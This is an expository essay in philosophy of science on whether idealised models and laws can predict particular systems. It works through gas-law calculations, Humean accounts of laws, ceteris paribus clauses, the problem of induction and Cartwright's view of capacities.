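# Can abstract theoretical models predict the behaviour of particular concrete systems?

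## What it means to apply a model to a particular system

A scientific model is a simplified description of a system, often a set of equations or causal relations, from which people derive conclusions. Astronomers model the planets as perfect spheres, ecologists model predators and prey with a pair of equations, and economists model buyers who know everything about the goods on sale. Philosophers of science call the real system that a model represents its *target system*. The question is when, if ever, a conclusion drawn from a model justifies a prediction about what one particular target will do.

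The question is hard because a derivation proves something about the model, while a prediction concerns a real system. For example, if the molecules of a gas have no size and do not attract one another, its pressure follows from its volume, temperature and amount, and this can be proved without examining a real gas. But the molecules in an actual steel cylinder do have size and do attract one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes learning about a model, which people do by building and manipulating it, from translating what they have learned into knowledge of the target system. Nearly all the philosophical problems arise in this second step.

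### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Abstraction means leaving features of the target out of the description without saying anything false about them. Idealisation means describing the target as having features that it is known not to have, such as zero friction. The philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones drew this distinction in 2005. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2025) quotes him as saying that idealisation "requires the assertion of a falsehood", while abstraction "involves the omission of a truth". Godfrey-Smith (2006) draws almost the same distinction in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*. His example is the simplest textbook model of natural selection, which tracks how common each variant of a single gene is. A biologist who describes a population only by those frequencies leaves out nearly everything about it, but the description may still be true.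 If she also assumes that the population is infinitely large, she is idealising, because that assumption is false.

Other writers use the words differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright allows an abstraction to say something false, for instance by neglecting a factor that makes a causal difference. The disagreement is partly about words, but the distinction between omitting a factor and saying something false about it is hard to maintain in mathematics. As Godfrey-Smith points out, a modeller who wants to "leave out" friction and also wants an equation usually has to imagine that there is no friction. An equation of motion with no friction term amounts to the claim that friction is zero.

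Frigg, in *Models and Theories*, offers a rule for telling abstraction from idealisation. When a teacher models a playground swing as an ideal pendulum, she leaves out the colour of the seat and the resistance of the air. Leaving out the colour is an abstraction because the model does not represent colour at all, but leaving out air resistance is an idealisation because the model does represent the forces on the swing and gets them wrong. Arnon Levy, in *Idealization and abstraction* (2021), ties idealisation to what the modeller knows and intends, which distinguishes it from plain error. That seems right, and it matters in practice because a modeller who knows which of her assumptions is false can try to work out how it affects her results.

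An abstract description can be true of a system and still not predict its behaviour unless we also assume that nothing it leaves out will make a difference. The Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith discusses for another purpose, is an example. It splits the evolutionary change in a population into parts, and it can be literally true of a real population because its fitness values are the ones the organisms turned out to have in a single generation. But biologists don't have those values until that generation has reproduced. To forecast the next generation, they have to assume something about future fitness. They usually assume that it stays constant, which Godfrey-Smith considers almost inevitably an idealisation.

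A *causal model* specifies which variables change which others when somebody intervenes on them. An ordinary equation, such as the ideal gas law, does not specify this. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas (R is a constant). If a gas is heated from 300 to 330 kelvin in a rigid cylinder, the law implies that its pressure rises by a tenth. If the same gas is heated under a freely moving piston, its volume rises by a tenth and its pressure stays the same. The equation holds in both cases. Which causal model applies depends on whether the gas can expand, and the equation does not include that information.

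### Explaining, predicting a class, predicting one case

People ask models to do quite different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Sometimes a model is used to explain a kind of phenomenon. The economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market explains the gap in price between new and used cars by a single factor, which is that sellers know more than buyers about a car's faults. It leaves out everything else that affects car prices. The model may still identify a real reason for the gap, and it should not be faulted for failing to forecast the price of a particular hatchback. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, very simple models of this sort usually predict poorly and seem to serve other purposes.

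A dealer who buys cars by the hundred wants to know what usually happens in a class of systems, such as how much value cars of a certain make lose on average in their first year. Errors about individual cars can cancel in that average. If half the cars sell for £2,000 more than she forecast and half for £2,000 less, her forecast is exactly right about the average, even though it is wrong by £2,000 about every car.

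This cancelling does not happen when someone sells a single car. The car also belongs to many classes, such as cars of that make, cars with a dented door, and cars whose owners are in a hurry. Each class has its own average, and the averages alone cannot be used to decide which one applies. A mechanic who has driven the car might predict its price better than any economist without being able to explain anything about the market.

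A model can be used to explain, to predict averages, or to forecast a single case, and the third use is what makes the question about particular systems difficult. People often confuse these uses. They defend a model by pointing to what it explains, or to how well it does on average, and then use it to forecast a single case. The defence may be sound and still give no support to the forecast.

### A cylinder of carbon dioxide

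Several philosophers have broken the application of a model into steps. In *Models and Representation* (1997), R. I. G. Hughes describes modelling in physics as a process in which elements of the model denote elements of the world, and the modeller demonstrates conclusions inside the model, then interprets them to get predictions. Bueno and a colleague (2019), writing about physical laws, describe a similar sequence in which the modeller immerses the relevant structure of the physical domain in a mathematical one, draws inferences there, and interprets the result physically. Both sequences end with interpretation, but a forecaster must also judge how far off the interpreted result may be.

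Suppose an engineer has a sealed one-litre cylinder that holds one mole of carbon dioxide, about 44 grams, at 300 kelvin (27 °C), and she wants to know the pressure inside. At every step in applying a model to the cylinder, she relies on a *bridging assumption*, a factual claim about the target system that must be true for the model's result to apply to it.

She starts by describing the cylinder in the model's terms: n = 1 mol, V = 1 L, T = 300 K. Labelling alone achieves very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses the suggestion that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does, and objects that the stipulation gives no clue how to learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker. The engineer's three numbers are useful because she takes them to be true of the cylinder. Her bridging assumptions are that it contains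 only carbon dioxide, that none of the gas has leaked or turned to liquid, and that the temperature is the same throughout.

Next she derives. The ideal gas law gives

P = nRT / V = (1 × 0.08314 × 300) / 1 ≈ 24.9 bar.

The van der Waals equation is a less idealised model of the same gas. It has one constant, b, for the room that the molecules take up and another, a, for their attraction to one another. For carbon dioxide a = 3.64 L² bar/mol² and b = 0.0427 L/mol, so

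P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V² = 24.94 / 0.9573 − 3.64 ≈ 22.4 bar.

The correction for size raises the calculated pressure by 1.1 bar and the correction for attraction lowers it by 3.6, so the corrected result is 2.5 bar below the uncorrected one. Both calculations are mathematically correct, so correct mathematics is not enough to predict the pressure in the cylinder. The bridging assumption at this step is that the quantities in the cylinder are related in the same way, or nearly the same way, as the quantities in the model.

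Mathematical shortcuts bring in assumptions of the same kind. In Frigg's example, the teacher replaces the sine of the swing's angle with the angle itself, because the exact equation is awkward to solve. At π/8 radians (22.5 degrees) the error is under 3 per cent, and it grows with the angle. The shortcut is therefore acceptable only if the child does not swing too high.

The engineer then has to translate the model's answer into something she could observe. Many gauges show pressure above that of the surrounding air, so 24.9 bar in the model would correspond to a reading of about 23.9 bar. This assumes that her gauge is of this type, that it works, and that the surrounding air is at about one bar. Translation can be much harder. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the resistance on the real ship. The Stanford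 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the relation between the two as complicated and nonlinear, and working it out can take a thorough study of its own.

Last, she judges the error in the ideal gas law's figure, which is about 11 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation's. Both figures are calculated, not measured, and the van der Waals equation is also idealised, since it treats a and b as fixed at all temperatures and densities. She can use the gap to estimate the ideal gas law's error only if the two corrections account for most of that error for this gas at this density. That is her bridging assumption, and calculations for other cylinders show why the particulars matter.

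| Carbon dioxide at 300 K | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals equation (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mol in 1 L | 24.9 | 22.4 |
| 0.9 mol in 1 L | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| 1 mol in 25 L | 0.998 | 0.994 |

In a 25-litre vessel the two models differ by less than half of one per cent, so hardly anyone would use the longer equation. The idealisation is just as false there as in the small cylinder, because the molecules are the same size, but it causes a much smaller error.

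Whether an error of 11 per cent matters depends on what the engineer wants the number for. If the cylinder has a safety valve that opens at an internal pressure of 40 bar, both models predict that the valve will stay shut. If it opens at 24 bar, only one of them does. Godfrey-Smith makes the general point that a description can be far from the truth and still be a good idealisation for a given purpose, or close to the truth and a bad one.

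Suppose she now measures the pressure, corrects for the outside air, and gets 22.4 bar. That fits the van der Waals equation if the cylinder is full, but it fits the ideal gas law equally well if a tenth of the gas has leaked out. She cannot tell from a single reading whether the model was wrong or her description of the cylinder was. She could easily check by weighing the cylinder. With an economy or a patient, this sort of check may be difficult or impossible, and the forecaster then has to rely on bridging assumptions that she cannot test one by one.

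### What might justify the bridging assumptions

Philosophers accept the arithmetic but disagree about what could entitle a forecaster to make assumptions like these about a system whose behaviour she has not yet observed. There are five main answers.

On the regularity view, laws are just patterns in what actually happens, so the cylinder is one more instance of a pattern. This view needs laws that are true of real objects, but Cartwright argues that the laws of physics, read that way, are not even approximately true. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, she argues instead that laws hold only because things have capacities, which are stable powers to contribute to an effect. A third answer is to replace a model's false assumptions with truer ones, one at a time, until the model fits the target, although *Deidealization* finds models much less flexible than this would require.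 A fourth, more modest answer treats the model as a template for a hypothesis, which investigators must fill in and test on the system they are studying. The fifth answer is that investigators may carry a causal result over to a new target if they know enough about how that target works.

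## The dilemma for laws understood as regularities

Philosophers who hold the regularity view call themselves Humeans, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume held that nobody can learn a matter of fact by reasoning from definitions alone, which matters to anyone who forecasts from a model. The engineer's derivation of 24.9 bar, for example, would be just as valid if carbon dioxide did not exist.

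He also held that past patterns do not prove future ones. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has always done so. This expectation rests on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and the only evidence for that assumption is that it has worked up to now, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that the past is a guide to the future. Philosophers call this the *problem of induction*. A forecaster therefore has to rely on a proof that is not about her cylinder and on observations of other cylinders.

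These points concern what people can know. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Dewar and Weatherall (2026) interpret Hume as denying only that we can know of necessary connections between distinct things. Modern Humeans typically make the stronger claim that no such connections exist. On their view, nothing in nature makes a heated gas expand, and the law only summarizes the individual cases in which heated gases do expand.

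### Laws as the best summary of what happens

The American philosopher David Lewis developed the leading version of the regularity view. He pictured the world as a mosaic of local facts, each about the qualities present at some point in space and time. Everything else, including laws and causes, depends on how these qualities are arranged. Loewer (1996), in *Humean Supervenience*, quotes Lewis's slogan that there is "no difference without difference in the arrangement of qualities". Two worlds that match in every local fact must therefore have the same laws.

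Most patterns in the mosaic are not laws. Perhaps nobody has ever sneezed on the summit of a certain hill, but no one would call that a law of nature. Lewis separates laws from accidents with the *best systems account*. Truths about the mosaic can be organised into many different deductive systems, each with axioms from which other statements follow. A system is stronger the more facts it implies, and simpler the fewer and shorter its axioms. A list of every event in history would be extremely strong but very complicated, while the single axiom "something exists" would be simple but very weak. The laws are the generalisations that follow from the system that best balances strength and simplicity. Adding the fact about sneezing would make the system longer but hardly any stronger, so it is not a law. The law of gravitation is a good candidate because one short equation covers the tides, falling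 stones and the orbits of the planets.

Sider (2025), in *Accept No Substitutes*, says the account is popular above all because it avoids the metaphysical excesses of its competitors. A Humean doesn't have to believe in a special kind of necessity that nobody has ever observed. Ismael, who has since become a critic, recalls in *Humean Disillusion* (2023) that many philosophers liked the account just as much for its simple explanation of how we know the laws. The facts that make a law true are of the same kind as the facts scientists collect as evidence for it, and scientists already use simplicity and strength to choose between theories.

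It also makes forecasting look simple, provided that the laws are true of actual things.

### A law for a fluid that does not exist

Idealised laws are not regularities, or at least not exact ones. Friend (2022), in *How to Be Humean about Idealization Laws*, uses a law from fluid mechanics to work through the resulting difficulty. He first points out that an equation alone is not a law, because it isn't yet about anything. In his view, a law has the form "if x is a system of type S, then x behaves in way F", where an equation supplies F but we still have to specify S.

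His equation is

τ = −μ ∂u/∂y.

Here τ is the shear stress in a moving fluid, which is roughly the drag between neighbouring layers. The viscosity is μ, and ∂u/∂y is how quickly the speed of the flow changes from one layer to the next. The equation is for incompressible fluids, whose density stays the same under any pressure. There are none. For real fluids there is a more accurate equation,

τ = −μ ∂u/∂y + (⅔μ − κ)(∇·v)I,

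in which κ is a second kind of viscosity that matters when a fluid expands or contracts, ∇·v is the rate at which it is expanding, and I (the identity tensor) makes the extra term act equally in all directions. If the fluid can't be compressed, ∇·v is zero, the extra term disappears and the short equation is left. The ideal gas law is related to the van der Waals equation in the same way, since anyone who sets a and b to zero in the van der Waals equation gets the ideal gas law back.

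If the S in the short equation's law is "real fluid", the law is false of nearly every fluid. It also contradicts the law that uses the long equation, because the two imply different stresses for the same fluids. A consistent system can contain at most one of them. Friend argues that it would be the long one, which is considerably more accurate and only slightly less simple.

Perhaps S should be "nearly incompressible fluid". Engineers treat a fluid as incompressible when it flows at less than 0.3 times the speed of sound, which keeps changes in its density below 5 per cent. In air at room temperature that is about 100 metres a second, so many real flows qualify. But the long equation is more accurate for these flows too. A system with one law for slow flows and another for fast ones would be more complicated and less accurate than one with a single law for all flows.

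The remaining option is to read the short law as being about fluids that do not compress at all. Nothing contradicts the law on this reading, because there are no such fluids. Friend adds that, according to the laws of fluid mechanics, none could exist. But logicians count any statement of the form "all Fs are Gs" as true if there are no Fs, so it is equally true that all perfectly incompressible fluids disobey the short equation. An engineer could not use the law to predict anything about water in a pipe, because water is not one of the fluids it covers.

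This reading also makes it hard to see why scientists use idealised laws. Friend quotes the philosopher of chemistry Woody, who observes that chemists use the ideal gas law to think about all gases, including those it describes badly, and treat their properties as deviations from the ideal. That practice would make little sense if the law concerned only gases that don't exist.

### Cartwright's dilemma and Lange's dilemma

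Friend calls his problem a dilemma of logical form. It can be called the *Humean dilemma* for short. In *Better Best Systems*, Backmann and Reutlinger (2014) discuss two older problems that resemble it while criticising a newer version of Lewis's account that gives each science a best system in its own vocabulary.

They use the name "Cartwright's dilemma" for a problem they think Nancy Cartwright stated most forcefully, in 1983. An idealised law is either false or *vacuous*, meaning it has no instances or hardly any. Their example is the law of demand: under perfect competition, and with supply constant, an increase in demand for a good raises its price. Perfect competition requires, among other things, that everyone in the market has complete information. The law is false if it is about real markets, and it has almost no instances if it is about perfectly competitive ones.

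Cartwright's own example is gravity. *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* argues that the law of gravitation does not describe the force between two bodies that are also electrically charged. In a hydrogen atom, the electrical attraction between the electron and the proton is about 10³⁹ times stronger than the gravitational attraction, so the law of gravitation gives nothing close to the actual force. Cartwright accepts that the law is true, or at least true within the theory, if it is restricted to bodies on which no other force acts. But the restricted law no longer helps to explain what happens in an atom.

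Lange's dilemma, which Marc Lange posed in 1993, concerns *ceteris paribus* clauses, the provisos that other things must be equal. "When demand rises, prices rise" is false without such a clause, because governments sometimes freeze prices and disasters sometimes cut buyers off from sellers. But if an economist adds "unless something interferes", and anything that stops a price from rising counts as interference, then the law would be true whatever prices did.

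A law can be vacuous because nothing meets its conditions, or trivial because it excuses every exception, and the difference affects what could be done about it. The law of demand has definite content about perfect markets, so someone might still find a way to connect them with real ones. "Prices rise unless they don't" is true by logic alone, so it has no content to connect with real markets. Friend's dilemma is closer to Cartwright's, because its triviality comes from the absence of incompressible fluids rather than from a clause that excuses every exception.

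The name "Humean dilemma" could mislead, because Humeans face other dilemmas. Hildebrand's *The Ideology of Pragmatic Humeanism* raises one for philosophers who let human goals and abilities help settle which system is best. Dewar and Weatherall raise another, about what a Humean should mean by "the laws" when asking what would have happened if someone had run an experiment twice.

### Repairing the law

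Humeans can try to repair idealised laws in several ways, but a logically sound repair might still be no use to an engineer who wants to know the pressure in a particular cylinder.

In 2001 David Braddon-Mitchell proposed that Humeans stop requiring laws to be exactly true. If laws are a compressed record of what happens, a little inaccuracy may be worth accepting for a much shorter record, just as people accept some loss of detail in a compressed photograph. Friend quotes his remark that someone who thinks laws are just pervasive regularities "shouldn't be obsessed with exceptionlessness". *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics* (2017) applies this idea to physics, treating exceptions to laws as by-products of compression.

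Friend accepts the proposal but doesn't think it rescues the short fluid equation, because the long one is available and much more accurate. Even if it did, it would not help much with prediction. A Humean judges the balance of truth, simplicity and strength over the entire history of the world, so an equation could count as a law and still be badly wrong in a few places. The engineer can't tell whether her cylinder is one of those places just from knowing that the equation is a law.

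Defenders of ceteris paribus clauses try to give the clause enough content that the law is no longer trivial. In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed, roughly, that every exception to the law must have an explanation that doesn't depend on the law. *Other Things Being Equal* contains a similar requirement, that real interfering factors must explain the apparent exceptions. Suppose demand for umbrellas rises in a wet spring but their price stays the same because the government has frozen it. Anyone can confirm the freeze without relying on the law of demand. On this view, someone who asserts the law claims that there is some such factor behind every exception, and that claim could be false.

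On this rough version, the requirement is too easy to meet. Even a made-up law such as "other things being equal, people who whistle have red hair" meets it. Most whistlers don't have red hair, but each dark-haired whistler has genes that explain his hair colour, and there is independent evidence for those genes.

Earman and Roberts (1999) doubt that anyone can make the clause precise. Nobody could write a finite list of everything that might stop a price from rising, so the law of demand seems "stuck with an irredeemably vague clause". Many possible interferences also lie outside economics. An earthquake can affect supply and demand, but an economist can't describe it in those terms. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that scientists who write "ceteris paribus" are pointing to some more respectable claim.

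One way to remove the vagueness is to name the exceptions. Markus Schrenk, whose view Backmann and Reutlinger discuss, would read a law about tigers as "all tigers have orange and black stripes, except Bino the albino tiger", with every other exception there ever is also listed. He imagines that an omniscient being could supply the list. Backmann and Reutlinger object that such a list gives no reason why Bino is an exception. This objection is decisive for forecasting, because a zookeeper with a pregnant tigress could only find out whether the cub is on the list by waiting until it is born.

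Jerry Fodor's account, which they also discuss, would be more useful to the zookeeper. He reads "ceteris paribus, Fs are Gs" as "everything that is F and also meets condition C is G", where C is whatever else is needed to guarantee the result. If she knew C and could check that the unborn cub met it, she could predict its stripes. But the ceteris paribus law would not help her discover C or check whether the cub met it. Lipton's *All Else Being Equal* (1999) makes a similar point about playing cards that stand when propped against each other. Having seen several pairs stand does not give someone a good reason to expect that the next pair will, because it may be outside on a windy day.

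Friend prefers to change what an idealised law is about. He reads the short fluid law as the claim that there is a law about all real fluids whose equation has the short equation as a special case. One equation is a special case of another if you can get it by fixing some of the other's variables, often at zero. Friend calls such claims *meta-laws*, because they are about laws. This one is not vacuous, because it concerns real fluids, and it cannot contradict the long law, because it follows from that law. Friend admits that the long law isn't perfectly accurate either, since peanut butter and mayonnaise, for example, depart from it considerably. So he still needs some of Braddon-Mitchell's tolerance for error.

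This repair explains how an idealised law can be about real things, but a meta-law gives very little support to a prediction. The meta-law here is that some law about gases has PV = nRT as a special case. This is equally true of the gas in the one-litre cylinder, where the choice between the two gas equations matters, and the gas in the 25-litre vessel, where it hardly does. The engineer has to know that the terms she is dropping are small in her vessel before she uses the shorter equation, but the meta-law would be just as true if they were enormous. Friend, however, set out to say what idealised laws are, and did not promise a rule for when to rely on them.

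### Rock, paper and scissor particles

Dewar and Weatherall argue that even if a Humean had a law that was exactly true of everything that ever happens, she would still have no good reason to use it to predict what happens in circumstances that nobody has tried.

The argument starts from the observation that experimenters mostly create situations that would not otherwise exist. In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted became the first experimenter to place a compass needle parallel to a wire and run a current through the wire, and he found that the needle turned. Earlier experimenters had placed the needle at right angles to the wire and seen nothing, because a needle in that position is already where the current would turn it. Experimenters who try a new arrangement assume that there is something to find out about it, whether or not anyone ever sets it up.

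Dewar and Weatherall's main example adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Tooley. Imagine a world with three species of particle: rock, paper and scissor. Whenever rock meets paper, the rock particle disappears and the paper particle takes over its mass and energy. Whenever paper meets scissor, the paper particle disappears and the scissor particle takes over its mass and energy. By chance, rock and scissor have never met. A physicist called Lucy gets a grant to bring them together, but the world ends just before she does so. The argument would be the same if she forgot about the experiment or gave up physics, so long as rock and scissor never met.

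Dewar and Weatherall argue that a Humean can't say, as most people would, that Lucy missed the chance to discover something. There were no meetings between rock and scissor to summarise, so a law about them would have made the system longer without making it stronger. On the Humean view, then, there was no law for Lucy to discover.

Lewis's theory of what would have happened gives an equally strange result. Roughly, he holds that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens, and that a world is more like ours if it largely obeys our laws. Suppose that Lucy's world has a law that one particle always destroys the other when they meet. Then if rock had met scissor, one would have destroyed the other. But no law determines which, so worlds where rock survives and worlds where scissor survives are equally similar to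 Lucy's, and it is false both that rock would have survived and that scissor would have.

A Humean could answer that physics is more unified than this. Perhaps the simplest summary of the other two interactions implies that rock beats scissor, even though rock and scissor particles have never interacted. Dewar and Weatherall reply that a Humean on the grants committee should then refuse to pay for the experiment, because the existing facts settle the law, and it will stay true as long as nobody brings a rock particle and a scissor particle together.

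This seems unfair to the committee. Its members know only a small part of the mosaic, and the best summary of that part may not be the best summary of the whole. Rock and scissor may meet elsewhere, and an experiment could provide evidence about what happens when they do. Dewar and Weatherall anticipate this answer and fairly ask why a Humean should expect a result in Lucy's laboratory to match what happens elsewhere, but this is now a question about induction.

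If Lucy does run the experiment, they say, her result helps to make the law what it is. She then has what philosophers call *maker's knowledge*, as an architect knows where the doors are because she put them there, and science is not supposed to be like that. A Humean can reply that the law is a summary of what happens in Lucy's world, and unsurprisingly depends on her experiment because the experiment is part of what happens. Nor did she choose the result when she chose to bring the particles together.

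Beebee (2000) offers a more general defence, arguing that many thought experiments against Lewis presuppose that laws govern what objects do, which Humeans reject. If she is right, only someone who already believes there was a law for Lucy to find will think she missed one. Dewar and Weatherall could respond that they rely on how scientists work and not just on intuitions about imaginary worlds. This makes their argument harder to dismiss than Tooley's original. But scientists might plan the same experiments if they expected only that nature would stay orderly, so Dewar and Weatherall's argument depends largely on whether a Humean is entitled to expect that.

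### Whether necessary connections would help

Dewar and Weatherall think she is not. They point out that the best summary of events near the Earth may have little in common with the best summary of all events everywhere. The obvious reply is that everyone faces the problem of induction, and Beebee has argued that believers in necessary connections can't solve it either.

Suppose rock and scissor particles will meet ten times in the whole history of a world. Either can win each meeting, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results. Lucy has seen the first nine meetings, and rock won them all. Only two of the possible sequences begin that way, one in which rock also wins the tenth and one in which scissor does.

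If Lucy began by treating all 1,024 sequences as equally likely, then after nine wins for rock, the probability that rock wins the tenth meeting is still one half. Suppose instead that she began by giving a quarter of her confidence to "rock always wins" and a quarter to "scissor always wins", and spread the remaining half evenly over all 1,024 sequences. After the same nine wins, she should be about 99.8 per cent confident that rock will win the tenth. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what she believed before she saw it.

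Critics think that Humeans aren't entitled to the second starting point. Humeans hold that any arrangement of local facts is possible. Ismael considers worlds whose history has no fixed end, and argues that a Humean could learn about objective probabilities there only by favouring some arrangements in advance. She thinks that favouring them plainly conflicts with Humean metaphysics. Dewar and Weatherall compare the Humean to someone who believes that a coin's tosses are independent, and so can't conclude from a hundred heads in a row that the coin always lands heads.

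But outcomes can all be possible without being equally likely. A Humean who denies that anything forces the particles to behave alike doesn't have to deny that they will, or treat each result as independent of the others. She can therefore adopt the second starting point without contradicting herself, but her only reason for doing so is that everyone who learns from experience starts from something like it.

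Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, denies that her opponents are better off. Suppose Lucy believes that some necessity makes rock win. Her nine observations fit a necessity that lasts for ever and one that lapses after nine meetings equally well. To be confident about the tenth meeting, she has to regard lapses as unlikely before seeing the evidence, just as the Humean has to regard disorder as unlikely. Ismael quotes a related complaint from Lewis, who could not see how knowing that two properties stand in a special relation could give anyone a reason to expect them to occur together in future.

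In a 2021 article that Dewar and Weatherall cite with approval, Harjit Bhogal replies that Humeans are still in a worse position. Anyone may be wrong about the future, but a Humean denies that there is any "glue" in the world to keep the future like the past. This objection has some force, because someone who believes in the glue can at least say what would explain the nine wins. A Humean can explain an event only by showing that it belongs to a simple and widespread pattern. In *Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, a survey of the debate, Bhogal thinks that whether Humeanism is viable depends on this difference about explanation.

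Yet Dewar and Weatherall believe that regularities extend to new times and places because regularities have done so in the regions people have observed. This reasoning is inductive, and they concede that Hume's problem applies to it. Their argument against Humeans may show that a Humean has trouble saying what experiments are *about*, but it gives non-Humeans no extra evidence that the next experiment will resemble the last.

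Setting the dispute aside does not give the engineer her forecast. If there are necessary connections in nature, she still has to find out which of them matter in her cylinder and how much difference each one makes, and if there are only patterns, she has to find out which one her cylinder belongs to. Either way, she needs to know something about carbon dioxide that stays the same from one vessel to another. Cartwright hopes to supply this by reading laws as descriptions of the powers that things have.

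## The view that models describe capacities

Atoms can hold only certain amounts of energy, and in most materials more of them are in a low-energy state than in a high one. Physicists call the opposite condition an *inversion*. When light of the right frequency passes through an inverted material, it makes the high-energy atoms release more light of the same kind, so the beam leaves stronger than it entered. Lasers depend on this effect, and Cartwright sums up the causal law behind it as "inversions amplify".

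The law is false as a regularity. Many inversions amplify nothing, because no light of the right frequency reaches them or because the rest of the material absorbs more light than the atoms add. Cartwright thinks the law ascribes a capacity to inversions, a stable power to strengthen light that experiments can isolate and that also operates outside them. She reads "aspirins relieve headaches" in the same way. The course notes *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* quote her argument that a single success matters a great deal, because aspirin could not have cured even one headache without the capacity to do so. That seems right, but headaches often go away by themselves, so someone first has to establish that the aspirin was responsible.

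John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that any cause may meet another that counteracts it, so causal laws should state *tendencies*, not results. A rising balloon is consistent with the law that heavy bodies tend to fall, because its weight still pulls it down while the air pushes it up harder. Such a law is both about real balloons and true of them, which is how Cartwright hopes to escape the Humean dilemma.

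### Using a result outside the experiment

Cartwright argues for capacities mainly from what scientists do. To find out what a cause does, an experimenter removes or blocks everything else that might affect the result. People then use her finding in places where those other influences are present. For example, a physicist who measures the force between two charged spheres in a screened apparatus expects the measurement to help explain lightning. He would have no reason to expect this if the experiment revealed only what happens in screened apparatus, but he does have a reason if charge has a capacity that it keeps without the screening.

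In *A Case Study in Realism*, Cartwright applies this argument to econometrics, the statistical study of economies. She borrows a 1944 example from Trygve Haavelmo, one of the field's founders. A driver on a flat, dry road could record how far he presses the accelerator and how fast the car then goes, and he would find a very accurate relation between the two. He could use this relation to hold the car at a chosen speed, but it might fail as soon as any part of the engine changed. Pressing the pedal does make the car go faster, but Cartwright denies that a small lever has a natural capacity to speed up cars, because the effect depends on how somebody has arranged the other parts.

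Economists often want a relation that will survive such changes. A simple demand equation is

q = αp + u,

where q is the quantity that buyers want, p is the price and u is a random shock. The number α measures how strongly the price affects demand, and it is normally negative. Economists estimate α from data about the economy as it has been. They then use it to forecast what will happen after something else has changed, such as a new production method that makes the good cheaper to supply. Cartwright argues that these two steps make sense together only if α measures a capacity, which price carries with it from the old situation to the new one.

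This shows what economists assume, but they could be wrong, and they may not need to assume so much. Cartwright also describes a rival school, around the British econometrician David Hendry, that looks for relations that stay the same when policies change but doesn't claim to have found the economy's fundamental principles. Its members test each relation for stability and correct it if it fails. A forecaster could do the same, since she relies on the relations staying the same and needn't decide what makes them stable.

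Hüttemann (1998), in *Laws and Dispositions*, gives a parallel argument that does not rely on causes. A carbon monoxide molecule both rotates and vibrates. To calculate its energy levels to a first approximation, physicists add the levels of something that only rotates to the levels of something that only vibrates. But no carbon monoxide molecule only rotates or only vibrates. Experimenters can measure the energy levels of the whole molecule, which has no separate rotational levels for them to measure. If laws applied only to systems that behave as the laws describe, the law for rotating things would not apply to carbon monoxide, and it would be puzzling that the calculation works.

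A regularity theorist might answer that there is only one law, for things that both rotate and vibrate, and that the laws for rotators and for vibrators follow from it when one of its terms is zero. Hüttemann replies that this only produces laws for isolated rotators and isolated vibrators, and doesn't explain why anyone may apply them to the parts of a molecule that does both. He proposes that a law describes how something behaves in isolation, but applies to anything disposed to behave that way if isolated.

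Hüttemann also explains how there can be evidence for a disposition that nothing ever fully displays. At low temperatures, the heat capacity of a pure crystal of lithium fluoride is proportional to the cube of its temperature. He assumes that no perfectly pure crystal has ever existed, but physicists can still measure crystals with fewer and fewer impurities and extrapolate to a crystal with none. If, at some fixed temperature, samples with 3, 2 and 1 per cent of impurities give readings of 106, 104 and 102, a pure crystal should give about 100. This works only if the heat capacity changes smoothly as the impurities disappear, whereas a glass that either breaks or doesn't gives no such series of readings.

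Extrapolation takes the physicist from impure crystals to the pure one, but a forecaster usually has to go in the other direction. She knows the law for pure crystals and wants to predict the heat capacity of an impure one. Besides the figure of 100 for the pure crystal, she needs to know that each per cent of impurity adds about 2, which may not hold for a different impurity. Hüttemann's argument gives good reason to think that the law is relevant to her crystal, but she needs further measurements to find out how far the crystal will depart from it.

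### Helium, ruby and xenon

In *Capacities and abstractions*, Cartwright (1989) uses lasers to show how much an abstract causal law leaves out. She compares a diagram of a particular helium-neon laser with a block diagram that fits any laser.

In a helium-neon laser, an electric current runs through a tube of helium and neon. Electrons in the current give energy to the helium atoms, which pass it on to neon atoms in collisions, and this creates an inversion in the neon. Mirrors at the two ends send light back and forth through the tube, and one of them lets a little of it out as a beam. In a ruby laser, a bright flash lamp typically supplies the energy to chromium ions in a solid crystal. The block diagram fits both lasers because it includes only what every laser needs, such as a source of energy and a material in which to create the inversion.

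Cartwright calls the step from the detailed diagram to the general one *material abstraction*. It leaves out the material in which a cause operates and everything that material does to the effect. A physicist who imagines a ball rolling down a frictionless slope also simplifies, but she knows which quantity she has set to zero and usually has some idea how to put it back. "Inversions amplify" has no term for the material at all, so anyone who wants a detailed law for a new kind of laser has to find out which features of the new material matter.

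The abstract law gives an engineer no reason to check a ruby's temperature, but the frequency at which ruby emits and amplifies light shifts as the crystal warms up. If she uses one ruby to strengthen the beam from another, she has to match their temperatures. Otherwise the light may arrive at a frequency that the second crystal hardly amplifies, even though it has a good inversion.

Her other case is a bubble chamber, a device in which particle physicists used to photograph the tracks of charged particles. It holds a liquid that is hotter than its normal boiling point but has not yet begun to boil. A charged particle passing through leaves a little energy behind, which starts the boiling and forms a trail of bubbles along its path. The American physicist Donald Glaser invented the device in the 1950s, and it worked well with several liquids, but no tracks appeared with pure xenon. Xenon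 releases much of the energy as a flash of light, so too little is left as heat to start the bubbles. Glaser and his colleagues got tracks by adding a small amount of ethylene, which suppresses the light.

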